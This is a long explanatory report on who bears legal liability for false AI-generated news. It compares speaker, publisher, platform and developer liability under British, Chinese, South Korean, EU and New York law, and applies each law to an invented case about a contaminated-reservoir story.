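# Who is liable for false AI-generated news: speakers, publishers, platforms or developers

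## AI-generated news, false-news laws and the parties who can be held liable

AI-generated news is text, images, audio or video that an AI system made wholly or largely and that somebody presents as a report of real events. It can be true, like a match report generated from a football score, or false, like fake footage of a minister resigning. When a false item causes harm, courts can't fine or jail the software, so the law has to hold a person or a company liable. Some countries hold whoever posted the item liable, while others choose the organisation that published it, the platform that spread it or the company whose model generated it. Many hold several of these parties liable at once.

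Governments wrote most false-news laws before anyone could generate a news site cheaply. In *Lawful but Awful*, Chesterman (2025) counted 45 national laws against false information online in 2016 and 151 in 2023. The number of countries with such a law rose from 37 to 102, more than half of UN members. He links the rise to the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, the Covid-19 pandemic, and the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

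Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive. In *Information disorder*, a study for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) instead limited "mis-information" to falsehoods shared without meaning harm, and added "mal-information" for true information spread in order to hurt someone. The wider sense of misinformation suits questions of liability better, because the poster's intent is not yet known when a story breaks.

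Statutes are often looser than either definition. Fewer than a quarter of the "fake news" laws covered in CNTI's *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good*, a 2024 study by a research group on news and technology, define the term. Loose definitions can include content nobody meant to include. Singapore's Media Literacy Council once listed satire as an example of fake news in a public campaign and had to issue a correction. Chesterman uses this case to argue that regulators should look for harm, not mere untruth.

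Four parties can be held liable for a false news item. The speaker is the person or account that posts or shares it. The publisher is an organisation that issues news under its own name and decides what appears. In many legal systems it has editorial responsibility, meaning legal responsibility for what it publishes. The platform, such as a social network or video site, hosts, ranks or distributes other people's content. Platforms often have hosting immunity, meaning they are not liable for what users post, sometimes on condition that they act once notified. The US version, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is especially broad, and *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) contrasts it with the heavier duties that European and British law now place on platforms. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or the product through which people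 use it. EU law calls the developer a "provider", while a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a newsroom.

### The reservoir story

To compare the laws, later sections apply each one to the same invented case. One person runs a local-news website. A chatbot writes 200 items a day for it, and no human reads them before they are published. One item falsely reports that the town's reservoir is contaminated. A platform shows the item to three million people, its own AI assistant repeats the claim as fact, and a bottling firm loses $100,000.

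The roles overlap even in this small case. The site's operator posted the item and runs the outlet that carried it, so one person is both speaker and publisher, and also a deployer under EU law. The platform only hosted the item, but the assistant's answer came from the platform's own product, which puts the platform in something like a developer's position for that one sentence. On these facts nobody lied, and the company that built the chatbot never saw the story.

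### What a law can do to the party it picks

The most serious liability is criminal. Under section 179 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, it is an offence to send a message conveying information the sender knows to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. The sender need not have created the content, so passing on a chatbot's words counts as sending them. The internet service that carries the message does not count as a sender, and a recognised news publisher cannot commit the offence.

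In a civil case, the injured party sues and receives any damages. The usual claim for false statements that damage a reputation is defamation. According to the law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), common-law liability for defamation has never required the defendant to have written the words, and the maker of a language model should be liable if a defective design led to the publication. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot made false statements about him and the January 2021 Capitol riot. Meese and Tan report that the case ended in a settlement, which does not bind later courts.

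Regulators can usually impose fines without a criminal trial, and the money goes to the state. In September 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcast services, fined a political consultant $6 million over automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from a primary. The commission had already decided that a 1991 telephone statute covers AI-generated voices without amendment.

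A correction order requires someone to attach an official correction to a statement that an authority has found false. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 is the standard example. The original statement normally stays online.

Other laws impose duties of process, which require a company to run its systems in a certain way. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to civic discourse, and to take measures against them. Whether a platform has met these duties does not depend on whether a false story is circulating. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for deceptive account verification, a deficient advertisement archive and poor access for researchers, not for any false post. Duties to put a visible label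 or machine-readable signal on AI output are also duties of process, though some of them fall on developers.

Legislators have mostly responded to false news with punishment. *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) examines laws that 80 countries passed or amended between 2010 and 2022. Its figures add up to 66 provisions for jail, 66 for fines, 32 for removing or correcting content and only 22 for administrative requirements such as transparency reports or media licences. The count leaves out prosecutions under older laws, which some countries rely on heavily, so it understates how often a person can go to prison over a false story.

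### What the party must have known or intended

Liability often depends on the mental element, meaning what a person must have known or intended. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sets out the familiar levels. In criminal law they run from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence, and in civil law they end with strict liability, which requires no fault. In the reservoir story, an operator who wanted a panic would have acted with purpose, and one who had seen a clean laboratory report and left the item up would have acted with knowledge. An operator who suspected that the chatbot invented things and ran it anyway looks reckless. One who never thought about the matter would be negligent if a reasonable person would have checked an item about drinking water. Under strict liability, the operator's state of mind would not matter.

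The British offence requires both knowledge and intention, but laws elsewhere can require less. Uzbekistan amended its criminal code in 2020 to punish the spread of false information, without requiring proof of malicious intent, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026). By 2025, the paper's dataset of laws and policies included 185 instruments aimed at people who knowingly share falsehoods and 69 that cover people who share them innocently or carelessly, up from 14 in 2018.

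AI makes it hard to apply laws that require intent or knowledge. According to *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on generative AI and existing law, neither developers nor users know what specific output a model will produce, and the model itself has no intent. A user who uses the output to commit a crime can still be guilty, but the developer may escape nearly all criminal liability, however much harm the output does.

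Hilbert thinks the relevant intention lies instead in people's choices about what the model would optimise for, what data it would learn from, who would use it and with what safeguards. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chose the die but not the particular roll. On his account, it is enough that someone's deliberate choices made that category of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the particular output, and courts can then divide responsibility among developer, deployer and user according to what each chose and could foresee.

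The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An offence that requires knowledge of a particular falsehood will rarely reach a developer, and Hilbert's argument does not change that. His argument is strongest where negligence or a defective product is enough for liability, which is mostly in civil law. But every developer of a chatbot can foresee that it will sometimes write false news, and so can every operator who publishes its output without reading it. Foreseeability alone therefore does little to divide the bottling firm's $100,000 between them. Hilbert himself lists how to divide liability among many parties as an unsolved gap. The four US cases he builds on concern addictive design, a video feed's recommendations, hiring software and a companion chatbot, not news.

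### Where countries have put the burden so far

Abbas and colleagues extended Chesterman's dataset to produce the broadest count of these laws. It covers 1995 to the end of 2025 and includes 409 coded instruments, of which 282 are in force, 85 are no longer in use, and 42 have a status the researchers could not confirm. They recorded 11 new instruments for 2016, 46 for 2023, 67 for 2024 and 71 for 2025.

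The team's 409 entries include 271 binding instruments, along with draft bills, codes of practice, guidelines and some policy reports. The increase from Chesterman's 151 to 409 therefore exaggerates the growth. On a like-for-like basis, binding instruments rose 32%, from 205 at the end of 2023 to 271 two years later.

The researchers sort the instruments into six regulatory models. Five apply to binding law and one to softer measures.

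| Model | What instruments of this kind do | Approximate share of binding instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal harm prevention | Fine or imprison people who create or knowingly spread prohibited content | 45% |
| Platform systems governance | Put duties on platforms, such as risk assessment, reporting and handling of complaints | 35% |
| Truth-policing | Empower a designated body to decide whether a claim is true, usually with powers to correct or remove it | 25% |
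| Victim-centred rights and remedies | Protect identifiable people, for instance against intimate deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) or impersonation | 6% |
| Provenance regulation | Require labels, watermarks or disclosure for AI-made content, or checks on who is posting | 4% |
| Resilience-based approaches | Promote media literacy and coordination without binding duties | Not applicable: roughly the 56 soft-law instruments |

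The shares add up to more than 100% because one law can follow several models. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act combines duties on platforms with transparency rules, and South Korea's 2024 law on sexual deepfakes includes both prison terms and remedies for victims.

The dataset also records whom each instrument targets. Of the instruments adopted before 2016, 38% targeted platforms, compared with 69% of those adopted from 2023 to 2025. Between those periods, the share targeting creators of false content fell from 89% to 65%, and the share targeting people who knowingly share it fell from 64% to 35%. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a move upstream, from individual speakers towards the systems that produce and distribute speech.

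The shift toward regulating platforms is real, but the percentages are shares of a fast-growing total. The yearly figures for 2023 to 2025 add up to 184 instruments, and 65% of them, about 120, were aimed at creators. Countries have added duties on platforms without giving up on punishing speakers. Not all of the new platform law is about false news. Half of the instruments from 2023 to 2025 deal with child safety, against 14% in the previous three years, and rules that keep children away from harmful material naturally fall on platforms. The published figures don't show how much of the rise from 38% to 69% would remain without the child-safety instruments.

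Some of the shift may also come from how the researchers searched. For the latest update they used specialist sources on the Digital Services Act, the British regulator's codes and new deepfake laws, where one would expect to find duties on platforms. They searched mostly in English, so countries that publish their laws in other languages are probably under-represented, and "no data" for a country does not mean it has no law.

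The main counts cover only national measures. They exclude US state laws, which contain much of the American regulation of election deepfakes, and the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, even though these bind 27 countries. The report also gives two totals for instruments that target creators, 277 in one chapter and 300 in another, which is a reason to rely on the percentages. Fines appear in 70% of the 409 instruments and imprisonment in 59%, but the dataset does not record how often these penalties have been used.

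Only 17 of the instruments adopted between 2023 and 2025, about 9%, mention deepfakes or AI-generated content. Those that require labels or watermarks deal mainly with pictures, sound and video, because written text is harder to identify and mark. In most countries, a false local news story written by a chatbot, like the one about the reservoir, therefore falls under rules that legislators wrote with human authors in mind.

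## Liability for the person who posts or spreads the story

The main argument for holding the poster liable is that a chatbot's words harm nobody until a person makes them public. Unlike the software, the poster has intentions, may be able to pay damages, and decides whether to check an item, publish it or take it down. On this view, it matters little that legislators had human authors in mind, because a human still publishes the story. A court can consider what the defendant knew and intended without first determining which tool produced the text.

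This kind of liability also lets legislators avoid defining artificial intelligence, which they have to do when they require labels on its output. A court judges one statement by one defendant after publication, so no company has to filter everybody's posts beforehand. Supporters expect it to make people more careful, too. In *The fine line between policing facts and silencing critics*, a mostly favourable opinion piece on South Korea's new law, Park Jin-wan (2026) argued that heavy damages would make people with large audiences think twice before posting.

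Britain, China and South Korea can all hold people liable for posting false news. They differ over how much the poster must have known, and that requirement decides most cases in which a chatbot wrote the story.

### Britain: the sender must know the story is false

The offence in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* came into force on 31 January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. Causing a message to be published counts as sending it, so someone who sets a chatbot to publish without review is probably the sender of everything it publishes. Posting a link can be enough, because the message then includes any content the reader can reach directly through the link.

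Section 179 requires a narrower state of mind than the two offences it replaced. According to *Communications Offences*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, the 1988 offence covered people who knew or believed that their information was false and wanted to cause distress or anxiety. The 2003 offence covered known falsehoods sent to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety. Section 179 requires actual knowledge that the information is false, and an aim to annoy is no longer enough. The sender must intend "non-trivial" harm, which the section does not define.

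Section 181 sets a lower bar for threats, covering a person who threatens death or serious harm and is reckless about whether someone will fear that the threat is real. Section 179 does not mention recklessness, so a poster who suspects that a chatbot made a story up but posts it anyway does not seem to commit that offence. English courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid finding out as if they knew, so a poster who never checks because he expects to find that the story is false still faces some risk.

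A threat to cause serious financial loss can be criminal under section 181, but section 179 covers only physical or psychological harm. A false story that ruins a business therefore falls outside section 179 unless the sender also meant to cause such harm. The sender need not intend to harm a particular person, as long as they intend to harm people who could foreseeably come across the message, including after others share it.

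Section 180 exempts recognised news publishers, licensed broadcasters and on-demand programme services. A newspaper that knowingly printed a false story generated by a chatbot would not commit this offence, though it might break other laws. For everyone else, the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both. In England and Wales, the maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 comes into force.

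The first prosecutions followed the riots of summer 2024. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), prosecutors chose some people accused of spreading disinformation online as test cases. A court jailed one man, Dimitrie Stoica, for three months after he pretended on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him.

Few people have been charged with or convicted of sending a false communication. Parallel Parliament's *Malicious Communications Act 1988* (2025), which reproduces a minister's written answer, lists 14 convictions for false communications in 2024 and 294 for threatening ones. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, cites prosecution records in which 23 people had been charged with sending a false communication. It reports 67 convictions in total under the Act, fewer than the minister's 308 for these two offences alone, so the two sets of figures probably come from different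 records or periods. The published figures do not show whether any case involved AI-made material.

*Britain's Free Speech Problem* (2026), by another campaign group, Big Brother Watch, gives far larger figures. It reports at least 62,199 arrests between 2021 and 2025, and 12,292 convictions in England and Wales, for section 179 and two other communications offences combined. The other two cover messages that are, for example, grossly offensive, indecent or menacing, and they must account for nearly all the convictions, which averaged almost 2,500 a year.

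The arrest figures do raise a fair concern about how police use such laws. Across the UK, forces made 3.4 arrests for every charge, and Cumbria's force arrested people at 43 times the rate of Staffordshire's. Big Brother Watch blames vague offences that leave officers too much discretion. That explanation fits "grossly offensive" better than an offence that requires the poster to know the claim is false. But police make an arrest before anyone has established what the poster knew, so the narrow wording protects people more from conviction than from arrest.

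When a parliamentarian asked in November 2025 how ministers would keep the offence from stifling free speech, the government replied that it covers only people who know the information is false and mean to cause harm (Parallel Parliament, *Freedom of Expression*, 2025). According to the CPS guidance, prosecutors must also be satisfied in every case that interfering with free expression is necessary and proportionate. But Laura Higson-Bliss, a legal academic at Keele University, concludes in her study of the false and threatening communications offences that they will not overcome many of the problems critics found in the older ones.

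### China: disaster rumours and a duty to check

China's Criminal Law treats false news differently depending on its subject. A paragraph added to Article 291-1 in 2015 covers invented information about dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. It applies to anyone who makes up such information and spreads it online or through other media, and to anyone who spreads it knowing it is made up. In both cases, the spread must seriously disturb public order. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious.

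The provision is broader than the British one because the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant intended harm. It is narrower in subject matter because it covers only emergencies, so it would not apply to a false story about a film star's divorce. Someone who asks a chatbot for a realistic report of an earthquake that never happened, and posts it as news, has plainly made the story up. It is much harder to say that a person made it up if the chatbot invented the earthquake without being asked to.

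A civil ruling from March 2026 goes further than the criminal provision. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, describes a Beijing case about AI-generated videos of a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely portrayed the host as an anxious insomniac who got through work on pills and alcohol, under pressure to spend 15 hours of every day on air. The agency behind the host took the user who had made the videos to court for damaging its own reputation, and won. The court ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation, but the newspaper did not report the amount.

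The court reasoned that people who use AI must verify its output before publishing it. The defendant had also failed to label the videos as AI-generated, which Chinese rules require, and had cited no sources. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that AI generation is no excuse for avoiding responsibility for whether content is true and lawful. On this reasoning, a user can be liable for failing to check content, even without knowing it was false.

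The ruling's reach is uncertain. The defendant broke the labelling rule as well as the duty to check, so the case does not settle whether someone who posts a properly labelled falsehood would be liable. The defendant also made the videos and chose to target a dead person, so the ruling may not extend to someone who shares a stranger's post in good faith. Chinese court decisions do not generally bind other courts, although this one has had publicity. The duty to check could affect many people, since China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025. It does not exempt developers, as an appeal court in Nanjing has held an AI provider liable for a defamatory falsehood its system generated, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

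### South Korea: higher damages for large channels

South Korea's revised Information and Communications Network Act, widely known as the "fake news" law, took effect on 7 July 2026. President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party passed it in December 2025 while the conservative opposition boycotted the vote. ABC News' *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect as journalists' raise concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the law to Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, who briefly imposed martial law in 2024 and defended it with unsubstantiated claims of election fraud that had circulated on YouTube.

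The definition of "false or manipulated" information is broad. According to Jung (2026), in *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*, which sets out the regulator's answers to common questions, it covers information that is wholly or partly untrue in substance, or that someone has altered so that audiences take it for fact. The definition applies whatever tool was used, so it covers a chatbot's invented report, as well as a cloned voice or doctored clip that audiences take for fact. A mostly accurate article with one wrong claim also seems to fit, a problem Park Jin-wan raises with the example of a sound article that rests on one flawed source.

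Anyone harmed by false information can bring an ordinary claim for compensation, but higher damages are available only against news organisations and large channels. A channel is large if its owner has posted at least three items in the past three months, earns income from them, and has either 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views. The regulator gives the example of a YouTuber with 150,000 subscribers.

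The poster must also have acted deliberately. Jung (2026), in *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*, describes the test as deliberately spreading false information that causes harm, in order to gain an unfair advantage, which can be political as well as financial. In ABC News's slightly different version, an aim to cause harm is enough on its own. If the claimant proves this, the court may award up to five times the proven loss. Separately, the media regulator can fine people up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) if they distribute information more than twice after a court has confirmed that it is false or manipulated.

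Reports are exempt from the higher damages if they serve the public interest and the outlet reasonably believed they were true when it published them. Whether a report serves the public interest depends partly on whether it concerns a public figure. The law's list of public figures includes election candidates, party leaders, certain high officials, media executives and the people who control major conglomerates, but not entertainers. Once someone sues, a court decides whether the exemption applies, so a newspaper with a good defence may still have to pay for a lawyer and wait for judgment.

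The law also gives platforms duties. On 8 July the regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, designated eight platforms (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*). Four are Korean (Naver, Kakao, Nate and DC Inside) and four are foreign (Google, Meta, X and TikTok). The threshold is an average of one million daily users over the last three months of 2025. The law does not cover private messages, but it may cover open chat rooms.

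The designated platforms must set up a complaints procedure, adopt their own policies on unlawful content and publish transparency reports. When a platform deletes a post or blocks an account, it must tell both sides why. They then have six months to object, and can also seek mediation. If the facts are hard to establish, the platform can rely on an outside fact-checking body. A platform that leaves up content already confirmed as unlawful faces surcharges, and its chief executive risks prosecution if the platform defies a formal order to remove the content.

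It is unclear how strictly these duties apply to ordinary false news. In its published answers, the regulator says a platform "may" delete false information that breaks the platform's own policies, and it discusses deletion orders only for hate speech. According to Park Ji-won, the orders also cover "other illegal content", and ABC News reports that platforms must take measures such as removal when they receive reports of false information. The commission's first orders should show which reading it prefers.

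Park Jin-wan supports the law by citing a Hyundai Research Institute estimate that fake news costs the Korean economy roughly 30 trillion won a year, about 1.9% of gross domestic product. The estimate suggests a serious problem but gives little indication of how much of that cost the new damages would prevent. He also argues that the law gives victims a faster remedy than ordinary litigation. That is doubtful, because a victim must still sue and prove a loss, and higher damages make a lawsuit more worthwhile but no quicker.

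Journalists' groups object that the law is vague and lacks safeguards for the press. The Journalists Association of Korea said the mere prospect of repeated damages claims could have an "unavoidable chilling effect", and the Seoul Foreign Correspondents' Club also expressed concern. Kim Hong-yeol, a professor at Duksung Women's University, expects people to censor themselves and internet companies to remove legitimate posts to avoid liability. A petition for repeal collected more than 140,000 signatures in a month.

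The commission replies that private platforms, not the government, decide whether a reported post is false, and that public-interest reporting is exempt. It also says the state supports fact-checking bodies, financially or otherwise, but does not intervene in their choice of topics or their findings. Shin Young-kyu, one of the commission's directors, added that the courts make the final decision and that their rulings will make the standards clearer.

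The exemption is a substantial answer for a newspaper that has reported properly. Leaving the decision to platforms is a weaker answer, because the state penalises platforms for leaving unlawful content up, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a similar penalty for removing too much. The companies also do not feel equipped to decide. Jung quotes a source familiar with Kakao's plans who said the company cannot investigate the motives behind each post or settle complex legal facts. Kakao and Naver intend to send difficult cases to an industry body, the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization.

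No award of higher damages under the revised law appears to have been reported by early December 2026, five months after it took effect. It is therefore still unclear how courts will distinguish deliberate falsehoods from careless ones, or how often the public-interest exemption will succeed.

### The reservoir story under the three laws

In the reservoir story, nobody read the item before the website published it. To show how much this matters, the table compares the operator in the story with two imaginary operators who knew more.

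| What the operator knew | England | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: never read the item | No offence | Probably no crime; possible civil liability for failing to check | Ordinary compensation at most, up to the $100,000 lost |
| Suspected that the chatbot invents things, published anyway | Probably no offence | Crime uncertain; possible civil liability | Probably ordinary compensation only |
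| Knew the item was false and wanted a panic | Up to six months in prison | Up to three years in prison, or seven if consequences are serious; possible civil liability | Up to $500,000 if the site counts as a news organisation or large channel |

In England the operator counts as the sender because he caused the website to publish the message. He does not need the exemption for news publishers, because he did not know the item was false. The exemption would probably not cover him anyway, since it requires editorial control and a standards code, among other things. If the water company emails him a clean test result the next morning, he will know the item is false, but leaving it online does not look like a new offence, because under the Act the offence occurs when the message is first sent. Reposting it to frighten people would be a new offence. The bottling firm's loss is not part of the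 offence, so the firm would need a separate civil claim to recover its money.

In China the story's subject fits the criminal provision well, since contaminated drinking water is a public danger. The operator's ignorance probably protects him under that provision too, but it would not protect him under the Beijing court's reasoning, because he checked nothing. The firm would have difficulty showing damage to its own reputation. The livestreaming agency could do that because the videos implied that someone had overworked the host. The reservoir story is about the town's water, so the firm would have to persuade a court that readers connected the story with its bottles.

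The outcome under Korean law depends on how views are counted as well as on intent. The site publishes far more than three items in three months, and it presumably earns money from advertising. If the law counts a channel's total monthly views, as Jung describes it, three million views of one item average a million a month over three months, well above the threshold. If the law instead averages views per item, and the other items attract few readers, the average is below 200, because at 200 items a day the site publishes about 18,000 items in that time. The operator might then escape as a small channel, unless the court treated the site as a news organisation.

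If the operator counts as large, the firm still has to prove that he spread the falsehood deliberately. If it did, the court could award up to $500,000, five times the firm's $100,000 loss. On the actual facts, it could not prove that he acted deliberately. The public-interest exemption would not cover him either, although drinking water is clearly a matter of public interest. It protects an outlet that believed its report on reasonable grounds, and he never read the report, so he had no belief about it.

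### Honest mistakes and operators abroad

Most people who pass on a chatbot's mistake will, like the operator, not know that it is false, but unlike him they will have read the item and believed it. More than 40% of respondents to a 2024 survey by South Korea's science ministry could not reliably tell real news from fake, so a court will often find it plausible that a poster was fooled. Laws that require knowledge do not make these people liable, and defenders of speaker liability can reasonably say that this is right, since a parent who believes and shares a false warning about tap water does not deserve prison or punitive damages.

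That defence is much weaker for the operator. He does not know what his site publishes because he has arranged not to know, and under a knowledge test this protects him. Reading each item before publication would increase his legal risk, since he might notice that one was false. A duty to check, like the one the Beijing court applied, removes the incentive not to read. But if the duty applied to everybody who shares a post, it would also make ordinary people liable for errors they had little chance of catching. One compromise would limit the duty to people who publish regularly, for income and to a large audience. South Korea already draws roughly that line, but uses it to decide who can face higher damages, and still requires proof of intent.

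Changing the mental element would not help if the operator lived abroad. The British offence covers acts done outside the UK only if the person habitually lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or the company was formed there. Someone in another country could invent the reservoir story and publish it to frighten the town without committing an offence under section 179. To collect on a civil judgment, the bottling firm would have to find the operator and persuade a court where he lives to enforce it, and a one-person website might not have $100,000.

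Park Jin-wan reports that in South Korea, global services such as YouTube and X can take weeks to act on requests to remove false content, whereas Naver and Kakao act much faster because they are subject to Korean jurisdiction. This helps explain why a law aimed at YouTubers also places duties on four foreign companies. If the operator is out of reach, the platform that showed his item to three million people may be the nearest party a domestic regulator can fine.

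## Liability for the news publisher

In common-law countries, a newspaper that prints a defamatory letter from a reader can be liable for it as if a staff reporter had written it. The case for holding publishers liable for AI-generated news extends this rule to stories written by a chatbot.

Publishers are also well placed to stop a false story. An editor can see the item before the public does, check it with the water company, and hold or drop it. A platform usually receives the item only when it is ready for an audience, and the chatbot's developer may never see it. A publisher also earns money from what it issues and, unlike an anonymous account, often has an address where a claimant can serve a lawsuit.

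Readers have an interest in knowing how a story was produced, because they tend to assume that someone at a news site checked the facts and have reason to trust the story less if nobody did. A law can therefore require publishers either to check AI text or to disclose that they did not. Such a law doesn't require officials to decide whether a story is true, because the duty depends on how the outlet produced it. It also gives operators like the one in the reservoir story a reason to read what they publish.

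The European Union has a law in force that requires publishers to label AI-generated content, and New York's legislature has passed a similar one. The two laws differ on which human contributions exempt a publisher from labelling.

### The EU duty to label unreviewed text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain each element. They do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

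When a newspaper's journalists draft articles with a chatbot, the newspaper is the deployer, not the journalists, because they act on its instructions. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, but the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. A platform that only carries other people's AI text is not a deployer either. The duty also applies to outlets outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text.

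Text counts as published when a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. It informs the public if it is meant to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety, and can be purely local. One of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

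The Commission excludes fantasy novels from this duty, along with news summaries that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for them. The platform's AI assistant in the reservoir story therefore probably falls outside the duty when it repeats the false claim to individual users.

Readers must be able to see the label without special tools or extra steps by the time they first encounter the text. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough. AI developers must separately put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce, but these marks do not replace the publisher's visible label.

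The exemption for reviewed work covers only text. If an outlet illustrated the reservoir story with a realistic AI-made picture of dead fish floating in that reservoir, it would have to label the picture even if an editor had carefully reviewed it.

National authorities enforce the duty, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses it is the lower of the two, so a website with a turnover of €100,000 risks at most €3,000. The lower limit protects small outlets from ruin, but someone who runs many cheap sites may find the fines tolerable.

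### Whether a glance counts as review

The Commission does not accept a spell-check or cursory approval as human review or editorial control. Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge and judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor who can, in practice, approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. An editorial policy that exists only on paper does not meet the standard, and neither does review by software. One of the Commission's examples of failure is a set of articles that one AI system writes and another edits before a person quickly checks the grammar.

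An outlet can also lose the exemption after a proper review. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then makes substantive changes to it, the outlet must label the new version.

The exemption also requires an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company to hold editorial responsibility. The Commission expects the outlet to make the responsible party's identity and contact details easy to find.

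These standards are strict but hard to enforce, because a careful review that finds no mistakes can leave the same text as a two-second approval. An authority therefore has to look at how the newsroom works. An outlet can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, published in June 2026. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having policies for review before publication and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. Outlets that do not sign must show compliance another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

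Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards, so serious newspapers don't need to build a second system of checks for AI text. But in some newsrooms the normal procedure is a quick read by an editor, and the Commission does not explain how an authority should treat an established procedure that falls short of fact-checking. Such an outlet could argue that following its usual procedure is enough, but the argument would be weak because the Commission rules out cursory approval in general terms.

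Even an editor who reviews an article honestly cannot see from the finished text what an AI tool left out. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Journalists set up AI tools to suit their own work, and those tools influenced which sources and perspectives they came across before anybody wrote a story. The researchers conclude that human approval is not enough evidence of editorial control.

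The study is about the diversity of news rather than its accuracy, and the interviews rest mainly on participants' accounts of their own habits. Still, the problem probably extends to fact-checking. An editor who checks a story only against the sources a chatbot supplied could easily miss the water company's denial.

A false story that an editor has properly reviewed does not breach Article 50(4), even if readers are not told that AI wrote it. Any liability for the falsehood comes from national law, such as defamation law. To claim the exemption from disclosure, the outlet has to name someone who is responsible and assert that a person checked the facts, and a claimant could use both against it in court.

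### Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives outlets a reason to review AI text by offering them some protection from platforms. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must let media outlets submit a declaration. In it, an outlet must state, among other things, that it is editorially independent, that it answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

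If the platform accepts the declaration and later wants to suspend the outlet's content or make it less visible for breaking the platform's terms, it must normally first explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply. The platform can still restrict the content after that. The protection does not cover illegal content or measures the platform takes to meet certain duties under the Digital Services Act.

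An outlet that labels its unreviewed AI articles complies with the AI Act, but it cannot truthfully make the declaration in Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act. Article 18 is therefore the stricter rule for outlets that want its protection. It is also hard to enforce, because the platform decides whether to accept the declaration and has little way of knowing whether a newsroom's editors read what they approve. A site that publishes hundreds of unread items a day loses nothing by ignoring Article 18 unless it would otherwise have qualified for the protection.

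### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act), bill S.8451-B, would require a label on any news content available in New York that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created." The label would go at the top of the page, image or video, and audio would need a spoken notice at the start.

The bill defines "news media" to include outlets that report weather, traffic, sport or entertainment, so it would cover newsletters and podcasts as well as broadcasters. According to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), the state attorney general could issue subpoenas, seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and ask a court to stop publication.

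The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 7 on 4 June 2026, and the Assembly passed it by 130 to 1 the next day. The bill was much broader when Senator Patricia Fahy introduced it in July 2025. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), earlier versions included privacy safeguards for sources, compulsory human oversight of AI systems, notice to staff about new AI tools, and provisions on job security. Only the labelling duty remained, so the final bill would not require human review.

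Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill, and no decision appears to have been reported by early December. If she signs, it will take effect 60 days later. Her record on AI disclosure is mixed. In December 2025 she signed a law that makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers. But *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November she rejected a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about possible errors. She objected that it covered all generative AI systems regardless of context, including artistic content, and might be unconstitutional. The FAIR News Act covers only news, which addresses her objection about artistic content but raises a stronger concern about press freedom.

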